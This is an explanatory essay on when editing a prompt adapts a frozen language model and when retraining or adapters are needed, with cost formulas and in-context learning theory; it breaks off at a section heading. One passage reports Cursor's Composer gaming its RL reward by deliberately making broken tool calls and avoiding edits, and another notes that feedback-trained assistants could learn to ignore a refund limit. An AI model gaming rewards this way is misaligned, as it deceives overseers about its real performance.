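# Prompting versus retraining: when changing only the prompt adapts a large model to a changed environment, and when it fails

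## What are prompting and retraining, and what counts as a changed environment?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and operate other programs, and the conditions they work under keep changing. Prices move, a database gets a new layout, a regulator issues a rule, or the supplier withdraws the model. The operator can adapt the model by prompting, which means changing the text the model receives before it answers, or by retraining, which means changing the numbers inside the model through further training.

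Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* that full retraining has become "increasingly expensive and often infeasible" as models grow. This is a familiar argument for using a few tailored prompts whenever something changes, but it doesn't justify prompting by itself, because their survey also covers many methods that train only a small part of the model.

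### Weights, tokens and the context window

The numbers inside a model are its weights, or parameters. Strictly speaking, weights are only one kind of parameter, but most people use both words for the whole set. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 104 billion as the number active at any one time. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and post-training then refines its abilities and behaviour, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes during adaptation.

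Models process text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word. One token is about 0.75 English words, by the rule of thumb in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026). The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists one million tokens for most current Claude models and 200,000 for the others. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Such limits exist because of attention, the operation that relates every token to every other. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

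The prompt is all the text that a model receives before it answers. The deployer writes one part, the system prompt, which applies to every conversation and which the user usually doesn't see. The rest includes the customer's question, the conversation so far and the order record that the assistant has just looked up, all of which take up room in the same context window.

A frozen model can still behave very differently when its prompt changes. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 book clinic appointments in a simulated office, and moved the clinic session to another location after the model had looked it up. With the same weights throughout, the model booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation step showed nothing extra, in 2 when it showed a reminder to check the source, with a link, and in 15 when it displayed the new location. The test was small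 and used one synthetic office, but the improvement over the reminder remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons the researchers made.

### One formula for both kinds of adaptation

A single line of notation covers both ways of adapting a model:

y ~ π(y | x, φ; θ)

Here x is the user's query, φ is the prompt around it, θ stands for the weights, and π is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer y. The sign ~ means that the model draws its answer at random from those probabilities, which is why the same question can get two different replies. Because the model produces an answer one token at a time, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

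π(y | x, φ; θ) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, φ, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

So the prompt and the weights both affect every token. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use nearly the same notation. They call θ the slow weights and φ the fast weights, because a person can easily edit text for a single task, while a change to the parameters persists across all tasks. Their φ also includes tool definitions and even the code of the harness, the program that manages a model's prompt, tools and sequence of steps.

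To speak of success one also needs a reward r(x, y), a score such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity to maximise is the average reward over the queries that actually arrive:

J(φ, θ) = E[r(x, y)]

The environment determines which queries the model receives and which answers are rewarded. If it changes, a pair (φ, θ) that scored well before may score badly. Adaptation means changing φ, θ or both to raise the score again.

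Prompting and retraining can sometimes have the same effect. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can train a model until its answers without a given prompt match the original model's answers with it, and that one can also search for a prompt that reproduces the effect of a weight update. The distinction may matter more in law, because the EU's AI Act puts different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus everything around it. Under that definition, editing a prompt changes the system but not the model.

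### From a small adapter to full retraining

"Retraining" covers operations of very different size. At the small end is the LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact correction to them. Within a model the weights sit in large tables, or matrices. If W is one of these, the adapted version is

W′ = W + ΔW, with ΔW = (α / r) · B · A

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their shared narrow dimension (the rank) and α sets the strength of the correction. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 131,072, which is less than one per cent. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained about 40 million parameters in one of their set-ups, on a model of some 30 billion. Some methods go smaller still and train only the bias terms,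 the constants that a network adds at each layer.

Full retraining may change every parameter. It can mean continuing from the existing weights on new data or starting from scratch, and the two differ greatly in cost. Any weight update risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Li and colleagues therefore tested their adapted models on general knowledge and instruction-following as well as on the task at hand.

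Weight updates also differ in what drives them. In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies model answers to copy. In preference optimisation the data are judgements of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts and the trainer scores them. One reinforcement learning method, GRPO, recurs in the experiments on prompts and weights. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's:

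Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely.

### From one instruction to a file of past attempts

A prompt can be a single sentence, but it can also include solved examples, documents that a search step fetches for the question (retrieval-augmented generation), descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the results those tools return. When a model does a task better because of examples or experience in its prompt, with its weights unchanged, researchers call this in-context learning. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context engineering" for managing all the material in the prompt,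 which is broader than wording instructions.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to finish a longer job, and much of its prompt is text it produced earlier. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), agents work through a series of 16 to 32 tasks in the same simulated application. They use a memory to save what they learn about where things are, and files called skills to save what they learn about the rules. Each task starts with a fresh conversation, but the saved text carries over. Such an agent can improve for weeks without any change to its weights, though it can also keep an old mistake for as long.

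People write most prompts by hand, but prompt optimisation searches automatically for a prompt that scores well on a set of example tasks. GEPA, the optimiser that Tiwari and colleagues use, runs the model on the examples, has a second model criticise the results in plain language, uses the criticism to draft new prompts, and keeps several prompts that do well on different parts of the task set.

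All of these are hard prompts, made of ordinary tokens that a person can read. A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors, lists of numbers that are placed in front of the input and don't correspond to words. It leaves the model's weights unchanged but requires training and access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Park and colleagues classify soft prompts separately from both weights and prompts, alongside other methods that inject numbers directly into the model's processing.

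### Five kinds of change

A model's environment is everything outside it on which its success depends: facts, tools, rules, users and goals. Huang and colleagues divide environmental changes into changes of rules, structure, permissions, resources and tool paths, plus mixtures of these. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do and how the environment responds. Both schemes suit laboratory studies, where the goal stays fixed and the researchers choose the model. Deployers also have to cope with new goals and new models, so five broader categories are more useful here: facts; tools and interfaces; rules and norms; goals; and the replacement of the underlying model.

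One example can illustrate all five. Suppose an online shop for kitchen equipment runs a refund assistant on a rented, frozen model. The system prompt describes the products, the order database, the refund policy and the tone to use, and ends with three sample conversations.

In March the shop starts to sell a cordless kettle with a lithium battery, which customers may not send back by post. The model's weights cannot contain this new fact, because its training data end at a knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists cutoffs from February 2025 to May 2026 for four models offered at the same time. The edit adds either a paragraph to the prompt, saying that the kettle has a battery and that the assistant should arrange a courier, or a product sheet to the folder from which the assistant retrieves documents.

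Then the shop's engineers rename the order database's "purchase_date" field to "order_placed_at". To keep up, the shop corrects the name in the tool description. If the assistant keeps notes, somebody has to correct those as well. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, a hypothetical reimbursement agent whose stored report-writing routine still uses a field that the current interface no longer has. Changes to tools and interfaces are routine in software, and *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around them, with a simulated web shop and an airline booking service whose data, tools and layouts are added, moved and removed between versions.

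Until now the assistant could grant refunds of up to $200 without a manager, but from June the limit is $120. The shop has to change that number in the policy paragraph, and if one of the three sample conversations ends with a $180 refund, it has to rewrite that conversation too. Otherwise the example will contradict the rule. Besides refund limits, rules and norms include who may approve what, which customers get exceptions, and what the law requires the assistant to disclose.

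A new performance target is harder to trace to a single line of the prompt. The shop used to judge the assistant by how many cases it closed in one reply, but now counts a case as settled only if the customer does not write again within seven days. In the notation, r has changed but the products, database and policy have not. The prompt edit replaces "settle the request in one reply where possible" with the new definition and an instruction to ask about open problems before closing, and perhaps swaps the brisk sample conversations for more patient ones.

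Last, the supplier retires the model. Anthropic's documentation, for example, marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated and refers users to a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Strictly, this changes the model rather than the environment, but it belongs on the list because the prompt's author faces the same problem: φ stays the same while something it depended on, here θ, changes. The author might reuse the old prompt unchanged, rewrite the format and length instructions that staff had tuned to the old model's behaviour, or run prompt optimisation again on the new model.

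In the first four cases the shop could leave the prompt alone and change θ, for instance by training an adapter on conversations that respect the $120 limit, if the supplier allows it. The fifth case also undoes this training, because ΔW corrects only the particular W it was trained on.

### Announced and unannounced change

A change is announced if the prompt states it. If the finance director emails the whole staff about the $120 limit but nobody edits the prompt, the change is unannounced for the assistant. Kadu and colleagues define a change so that the event in the application and its disclosure to the model are separate operations. Their reminder to check the source, which withholds the new location, falls somewhere between announced and unannounced.

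Singh and colleagues measure this distinction. They write a task as an instruction, an environment and a grader, then alter only the environment so that a strategy that used to work no longer does, for example by making a folder read-only. The task remains solvable. The adaptation gap is the drop in success rate from the original task to the altered one. In a further version, the instruction also states what has changed but gives no advice on how to respond. If an agent passed 80 per cent of the original tasks, 50 per cent of the altered ones and 70 per cent once told of the change, the gap would be 30 points, and disclosure would recover 20 of them. The other 10 points would reflect difficulty adapting even when the prompt states the change.

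Unannounced changes also differ in how easily a model can discover them. The renamed database field is easy to notice because the assistant's first query returns an error. The assistant can find out about the battery in the kettle if it opens the product page. But if the payment system does not enforce the new limit, a $150 refund goes through in June as it did in May, and the assistant gets no error.

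## Why not retrain the model whenever something changes?

The kitchen shop in the example above could in principle have retrained the model after each of its five changes. The standard argument against doing so predates most of the models now in use. The survey *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins by stating that large language models "are not amenable to frequent re-training" because their size makes training so expensive.

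The argument against retraining has six premises. Training every parameter takes an enormous amount of computing. It requires labelled data that fit the new circumstances. It takes weeks or months, during which the old model keeps giving outdated answers. The developer has to repeat the safety and quality tests on every new set of weights. Training on new material damages old abilities. Most companies couldn't retrain anyway, because they rent a model whose weights the supplier keeps private. The conclusion is that a deployer should leave the weights alone and write a better prompt.

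These premises are mostly true of full retraining, but a shop with a new refund limit would not retrain all 2.8 trillion parameters. Its realistic alternative to a new prompt is an adapter, and the argument changes when prompting is compared with that.

### What a frontier training run costs

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023, when GPT-4 came out. These estimates, cited in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, come from the model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They include energy and the price of the hardware spread over the length of the run, and are very uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. In that analysis, hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the development cost, research staff 29 to 49 per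 cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The emissions are still considerable. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, released an estimated 72,816 tons of CO₂ equivalent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Company-wide figures are much larger, but they are a poor guide to the cost of one retraining. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These totals also cover research and serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) separates out the runs that produced released models. At OpenAI in 2024, these took about $500 million of a $5 billion R&D compute budget. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took 22.6 per cent of $141 million and 12.3 per cent of $216 million,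 or about $32 million and $27 million for roughly a year's worth of models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A developer who repeats a known recipe on fresh data can skip much of that, so R&D compute budgets overstate the cost of a repeat by a factor of perhaps four to ten.

Still, even the lowest of these figures is far more than anyone would pay to update a model about a kettle, so the compute premise holds for training from scratch.

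### What an adapter costs

Denain and Wu convert computing into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a training run that uses 15 to 35 per cent of that speed, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour.

The same formula gives the cost of training an adapter. If a company trains one on 2,000 sample conversations of 2,500 tokens each, going through them three times, it processes 15 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, that is about 9.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 17.5 hours on one chip at 15 per cent utilisation. At $3 an hour, this costs about $53. A real job would cost several times more, because trillions of weights don't fit on one chip and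 the chips that share them spend time waiting for each other, but even ten times as much would be only $530.

So with an adapter, compute is hardly a reason to avoid retraining. An adapter also removes most of the delay, since eight chips in parallel could do the same job in an afternoon. The remaining expense is mostly people's time, spent collecting examples and checking the result.

Retraining can still take a lot of compute when it starts from existing weights. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on a model it had already pre-trained, and this further training used more compute than the pre-training had. A new tone of voice needs little further training, but a large improvement in programming ability may need more than the original run.

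### Data and forgetting

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, tested how little data an adapter needs to learn from. They had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. Half were doctoral students who wrote paper abstracts, and half were professionals who made data visualisations. The participants corrected the agent's plans, edited its files and sent it messages until they were satisfied. For ten of them, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter after each session, with the agent's first attempt as the worse answer and the final corrected version as the better one. For another ten, they left the weights unchanged and wrote the lessons into memory and skill files. The last ten worked with an agent that didn't adapt.

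Training on just 20 sessions produced an adapter that raised the agent's unaided success rate from 82.8 to 86.5 per cent on abstracts and from 69.0 to 81.1 per cent on visualisations. This is evidence against the idea that weight updates always need thousands of labelled examples, though each session took an expert's time. The kind of data also mattered. In preliminary trials, Wang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning based only on scores for the agent's own attempts, but the scores stayed at around 0.3 to 0.4 out of 1, apparently because the agent rarely found a good solution to reinforce.

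The shop's data problem is mostly one of timing. When the refund limit drops to $120 one morning in June, no past conversations follow the new rule, and many follow the old one. Someone can update the prompt by changing one number, but has to write or generate examples before training can start, just as the makers of a safety classifier need new labels when their content policy changes.

Forgetting is harder to quantify. Besides the loss of earlier tasks, Wu and colleagues describe cross-stage forgetting, in which a model returns to an earlier stage of training and loses what it learned in a later one. For example, if a developer resumes pre-training a finished assistant on this year's news, the assistant may become worse at following instructions, and the developer then has to repeat some of the later stages. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored training data from earlier rounds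 with the new data. Another is O-LoRA, which trains each new adapter in directions at right angles to the previous ones so that they interfere less. Replay adds data and compute to every update, and with either remedy the developer still has to test the old abilities.

An adapter makes the damage reversible, because the shop can unload it to restore the old model. But while the adapter is loaded, the model can do worse on everything outside the training examples. Retraining may also cause problems later, since Tiwari and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the weights alone impairs later learning.

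Lessons stored as text can also interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues merged the notes from several users into one shared file and gave it to an unadapted agent, whose success on new writing tasks then fell by 2.7 per cent. Training a single adapter on everyone's data lowered success by 2.3 per cent, while averaging the individual adapters raised it by 1 per cent. The study had few users, so the ranking of the three methods is not very reliable. The results do suggest that part of what people call forgetting comes from combining conflicting lessons, whether they are stored in text or in weights.

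### Models that change every few hours

Cursor also provides the best evidence against the claim that frequent retraining is impractical. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next training step.

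The speed follows from the method. Cursor uses a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how to improve a model from that model's own recent behaviour, so after every update the old data lose their value and the company needs new ones. The reward is simple in outline. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

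0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its guess is probably wrong. The resulting version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

Composer, Cursor's larger agent for whole programming tasks, is a stronger case than Tab, which does one narrow job. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours, which makes it possible to retrain the whole model several times a day. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison with live users, the retrained Composer 1.5 wrote edits that were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13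 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

Testing is still necessary, though. Cursor runs every candidate through its evaluation suites before release because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. Some faults still reached live use. Cursor's training system originally threw away examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by deliberately making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed this second habit when monitoring showed the rate of edits falling, and they changed the reward. An adapter trained by reinforcement learning has the same risk.

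The shop could copy little of this, because it lacks the traffic, the weights, and a reward that matches what it wants. I think the missing reward is the most serious obstacle, because it would remain even if the shop grew. A programmer who rejects a suggestion gives Cursor accurate information about it. But a customer who receives $150 in June is delighted, so an assistant that learned from customers' reactions would learn to ignore the $120 limit. Continuous retraining on user feedback suits changes that show up in the feedback, such as shifting tastes or new programming habits, but it doesn't help with a rule that exists only in a memo from the finance director.

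### Who still lets customers train

Customers can retrain a closed model only if its supplier offers training as a service. OpenAI, one of the largest suppliers, is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026 it closed the platform to organisations that had never used it. Since July 2, an organisation has also needed to have run a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days to start a new training job. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start one. Sawers (2026) attributes the withdrawal partly to newer models needing less fine-tuning.

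Customers can keep using the models they have already tuned, but only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI has scheduled tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026, about 18 months after that model's snapshot date. On the company's forum, in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing that had gone into a tuned model would be wasted. In effect they would be, because the customer never had a copy of the weights and can't move them elsewhere.

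A prompt survives this kind of decision much better. OpenAI also scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, and it advised customers to copy the text into their own software.

Open-weight models avoid the access problem. Wang and colleagues trained their adapters through Tinker, a paid service that hosts and trains such models. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continuing both the pre-training and the reinforcement learning. So a company that insists on a particular closed model may have no way to train it, while one willing to switch to an open model can do nearly any training it has the budget and staff for.

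### Long prompts cost money on every call

Prompting also takes compute, which the comparison with training has so far left out. The model processes the whole prompt again on every call, and an agent may make dozens of calls for one task.

Wang and colleagues found that weight-adapted agents needed 62.6 per cent fewer input tokens on writing tasks and 88.3 per cent fewer on visualisation tasks than context-adapted agents, which kept their lessons in text. The context-adapted agents also produced longer output than unadapted agents, by 20.1 per cent on writing and 6.1 per cent on visualisation, and nearly all of the extra length was in messages to the user. The weight-adapted agents' output was shorter than that of unadapted agents, by 9.1 per cent on writing and 4.4 per cent on visualisation.

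The notes and the adapters improved the work by similar amounts. The notes raised success from 81.7 to 85.4 per cent on abstracts and from 77.0 to 86.9 per cent on visualisations, gains of 3.7 and 9.9 points, while the adapters gained 3.7 and 12.1 points. Each method was tested on each task by a different group of only five people, so the gap of about two points on visualisations could easily come from who was in which group. The gap in input tokens is too large to explain that way.

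The difference in the amount of input overstates the difference in cost, however. Most suppliers store the processed opening of a prompt for a while and charge much less for it, often a tenth of the normal price, when the next call starts with the same text. If all the extra input in this experiment had come from a cache and the rest had been charged at full price, the context-adapted agents' input would have cost about 17 per cent more than the adapters' on writing and about 75 per cent more on visualisation.

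### The break-even point

The two costs fit into one inequality. Let L be the number of extra tokens in the prompt, p the price of one token, Q the number of calls before the next change, and T the cost of training an adapter, including data and testing. The prompt is cheaper as long as

Q · L · p < T

and the break-even point is Q* = T / (L · p). With 5,000 extra tokens at $0.50 per million, the prompt costs a quarter of a cent per call. If T is $10,000, the adapter pays for itself after 4 million calls.

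The result depends heavily on p. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both cost $5 per million input tokens, so the $0.50 in this example is their price after a 90 per cent discount for cached text. According to Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, mid-tier models offered 90 per cent of a flagship's capability at one-sixth of the cost by September.

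| Type of model and price | Price per million input tokens | Cost of 5,000 extra tokens | Calls until the prompt has cost $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, full price | $5.00 | $0.025 | 400,000 |
| Mid-tier, full price | $0.83 | $0.0042 | 2.4 million |
| Flagship, cached | $0.50 | $0.0025 | 4 million |
| Mid-tier, cached | $0.083 | $0.00042 | 24 million |

If the shop's assistant makes 6,000 calls a day, an adapter would pay for itself in 67 days at the full flagship price. With caching it would take 22 months, which is longer than OpenAI kept GPT-4.1 nano available for customers who had tuned it. Caching only helps when calls arrive close together, so calls cost closer to the full price when traffic is low, but it also takes longer to make enough of them to recover the adapter's cost.

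L should count only the tokens that the change adds. For the new refund limit, L is zero because "$120" replaces "$200", so training is never cheaper, whatever the volume of traffic. The paragraph about the kettle might add 60 tokens, and at the cached flagship price training would break even at about 333 million calls. An adapter makes financial sense for a long body of instructions that rarely changes, such as a house style or a large set of worked examples. The cost argument against retraining is strongest for the small, frequent edits that most people have in mind when they talk about a changing environment.

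Because a changed prompt also needs testing, T should include only the additional testing and data that the adapter requires. A company that runs its own tuned model also has to pay for the machines. At Denain and Wu's prices, running one chip all month costs between $1,080 and $2,160, which would pay for the 5,000 extra tokens on roughly 430,000 to 860,000 calls at the cached flagship price. A small deployment may therefore never break even, however cheap the training was.

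Prices are also falling while the calls accumulate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of input tokens fell that fast and the shop kept moving to the cheapest equivalent model, a year of steady traffic would cost about 36 per cent of what it would at today's price, and the break-even point would rise from 4 million calls to about 11 million. Each move would also make an existing adapter useless.

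The formula leaves out a saving that can outweigh all the others: training may let a company use a smaller model. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, Composer's developers said its price is about a tenth of Claude Opus's because they devote all its weights to software engineering inside Cursor. Suppose an adapter let the shop move from a flagship model to a mid-tier one, with 20,000 input tokens per call and no caching. The shop would save about 8 cents a call and recover the adapter's $10,000 cost after about 120,000 calls, or 20 days, without shortening the prompt. This saving counts in favour of training only if the smaller model could not have done the job with a good prompt.

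## How does a prompt change a frozen model, and what can it not do in principle?

Whether a company needs an adapter, a bigger model or just a better prompt depends on what a prompt can do to a frozen model. Some researchers examine what a prompt changes inside a running model, and others prove theorems about what any prompt could achieve. Some of these theorems show that a prompt can make a model compute anything, while others show that no prompt can make a model produce two particular outputs. These results differ mainly because they are about different models.

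### How attention reads the prompt

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A prompt can change only these activations, because the weights are the same for every input.

Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes every token separately. In the attention step, the weights turn the vector at position i into a query qᵢ, and the vector at every position j into a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The share of attention that position i gives to position j is

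Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ)

and the layer adds the weighted average Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ to the vector at position i.

Suppose the shop's refund assistant is about to state the refund limit and attends to only three tokens. If the query scores 4 against the key of "$120" and 1 against each of the other two keys, "$120" gets 91 per cent of the attention, and its value vector makes up most of what the layer adds. With the prompt used before June, the same weights would have retrieved "$200". A real model has many attention heads in each layer, which perform this operation in parallel with different weights. It also has dozens of layers, so later heads work on vectors that earlier heads have already mixed.

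Heads can work together to follow a general rule. The best-understood example is the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it with the name Michael Jordan. When the name first appears, a head in an early layer adds to the vector for "Jordan" the information that "Michael" came just before it. When "Michael" appears again, a head in a later layer uses that information to locate "Jordan" and copy it. Since the rule doesn't depend on the name, the same heads can continue a repeated product code that was not in the training data.

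In small models made only of attention layers, disabling these heads damages in-context learning, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. In large models, the mechanism has more parts and the evidence is mostly behavioural.

A model's ability to read a prompt is itself a result of training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the training time a minimal transformer needs to acquire an induction head grows with the square of the context length. A frozen model has only the reading skills it learned in training, and a prompt cannot add an attention head.

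### Inferring the task

One explanation of in-context learning treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model should do. It goes back to a 2021 paper by Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. During pre-training a model meets many kinds of text, such as word lists with translations, reviews with star ratings and questions with answers. If C is the prompt, x the query and c one of these learned tasks, an ideal predictor would compute

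p(y | x, C) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | C), summed over all tasks c

The model estimates how likely each task is given the prompt, and weights each task's answers accordingly. Suppose French translation starts with a probability of 10 per cent, and the prompt contains the line "spoon → cuillère". If this line has a probability of 0.5 under French translation and 0.001 under the other tasks, this single example raises the probability of French translation to 98 per cent. A task that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples the prompt contains.

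Training on many tasks favours predictions close to those this formula gives, but the trained model doesn't compute the formula explicitly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Training also fixes how much weight the model gives the examples relative to its prior expectations, and *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) criticises ordinary in-context learning for giving users no direct way to adjust this.

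Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested the theory on networks small enough that their predictions could be compared with the exact Bayesian answer. They trained the networks on sequences of coin flips, using a coin with a random bias for each sequence. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1) / (n + 2). They then searched for a prefix that would fit the network to a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time.

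A prefix of six flips is too short to set the predicted chance of heads at 20 per cent. One head gives 2/8, or 25 per cent, and no heads gives 12.5 per cent. In theory, a prefix of 998 flips with 199 heads would give exactly 20 per cent, and later flips would hardly change it. In the experiment, none of the 64 possible six-flip prefixes was optimal, but a soft prompt of six vectors was.

In the next target, half the sequences came from the 20 per cent coin and half from a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. After eight heads in ten flips, an ideal predictor for this mixture gives an 80 per cent chance of heads, but the network's learned rule gives 9/12, or 75 per cent. No sequence of flips fixes this, because more evidence always narrows the network's estimate to a single bias, and predicting the mixture requires keeping two. Soft prompts helped but never reached the optimum, even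 with 25 vectors. Full retraining and a LoRA adapter both reached it on the transformer version of the network. Both coins were familiar from training, so a prompt can fail even when the task contains nothing strictly new.

A language model has options that the coin network lacks, because its training text is full of sentences that state alternatives and conditions. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as a new task for a model of that size. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) nevertheless applies the Bayesian account to large models, using one formula for the effects of both text and activation steering, which adds numbers directly to a model's activations.

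### The task as a vector

If a prompt tells a model which task to do, that information has to be somewhere in the model's activations. Todd and colleagues found some of it in 2024 (summarised in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, 2025). They gave a model prompts with a few examples of a task, recorded the outputs of a small set of attention heads in the middle layers, and averaged them into a single "function vector". Adding this vector to the activations made the model do the task even when its prompt contained no examples. Hendel and colleagues published a similar method in 2023, but took the vector from the whole stream of activations instead of from selected heads (explained in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026).

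*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) confirms that such vectors can restore a task without examples or instructions. It also finds several types of task representation, which vary with the difficulty of the task and the structure of the surrounding prompt, so one vector probably doesn't capture everything that a long system prompt does.

Researchers have also long disputed how much models learn from the examples in a prompt. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) reports that when Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in example prompts with random ones in 2022, performance on certain text tasks hardly dropped. The examples apparently indicated the kind of input and output without teaching the model the connection between them. But in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the model has to use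 the answers in the examples. The prompts contain sums that are all off by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model learns to add one to every result. The proposed mechanism resembles an induction head that copies a function, "+1", instead of a token. The model then applies this function on top of the ordinary addition it already knows.

### Reading examples and training on them

In another set of theories, reading examples amounts to a small round of training. The similarity is easiest to see in linear regression, where the aim is to find a vector w such that y ≈ w · x. Suppose training starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, the basic procedure for training neural networks, on examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). With squared error and step size η, the result is

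w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = η Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

This is nearly the attention formula, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example outputs as values. Only the exponential that turns scores into shares is missing. An attention layer can therefore return the same prediction as a model that took a training step on the examples, without changing the layer's own weights.

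Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on such regression problems do behave much like this, according to *Context Collapse* (2026). Ahn and colleagues then proved that the best one-layer transformer performs one step of a refined form of gradient descent, and that each additional layer can perform another. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a simplified setting in which the effect of the context exactly equals one gradient step on the weights. It calls this an existence proof that a model could learn this way. This does not show that language models do so with ordinary text, and regression on numbers is very different from applying a refund policy. An update of this kind also disappears when the prompt is removed.

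These explanations overlap. In linear regression with random noise, for example, the Bayesian prediction is a standard regression formula that gradient descent can approximate.

### Selecting a skill and teaching one

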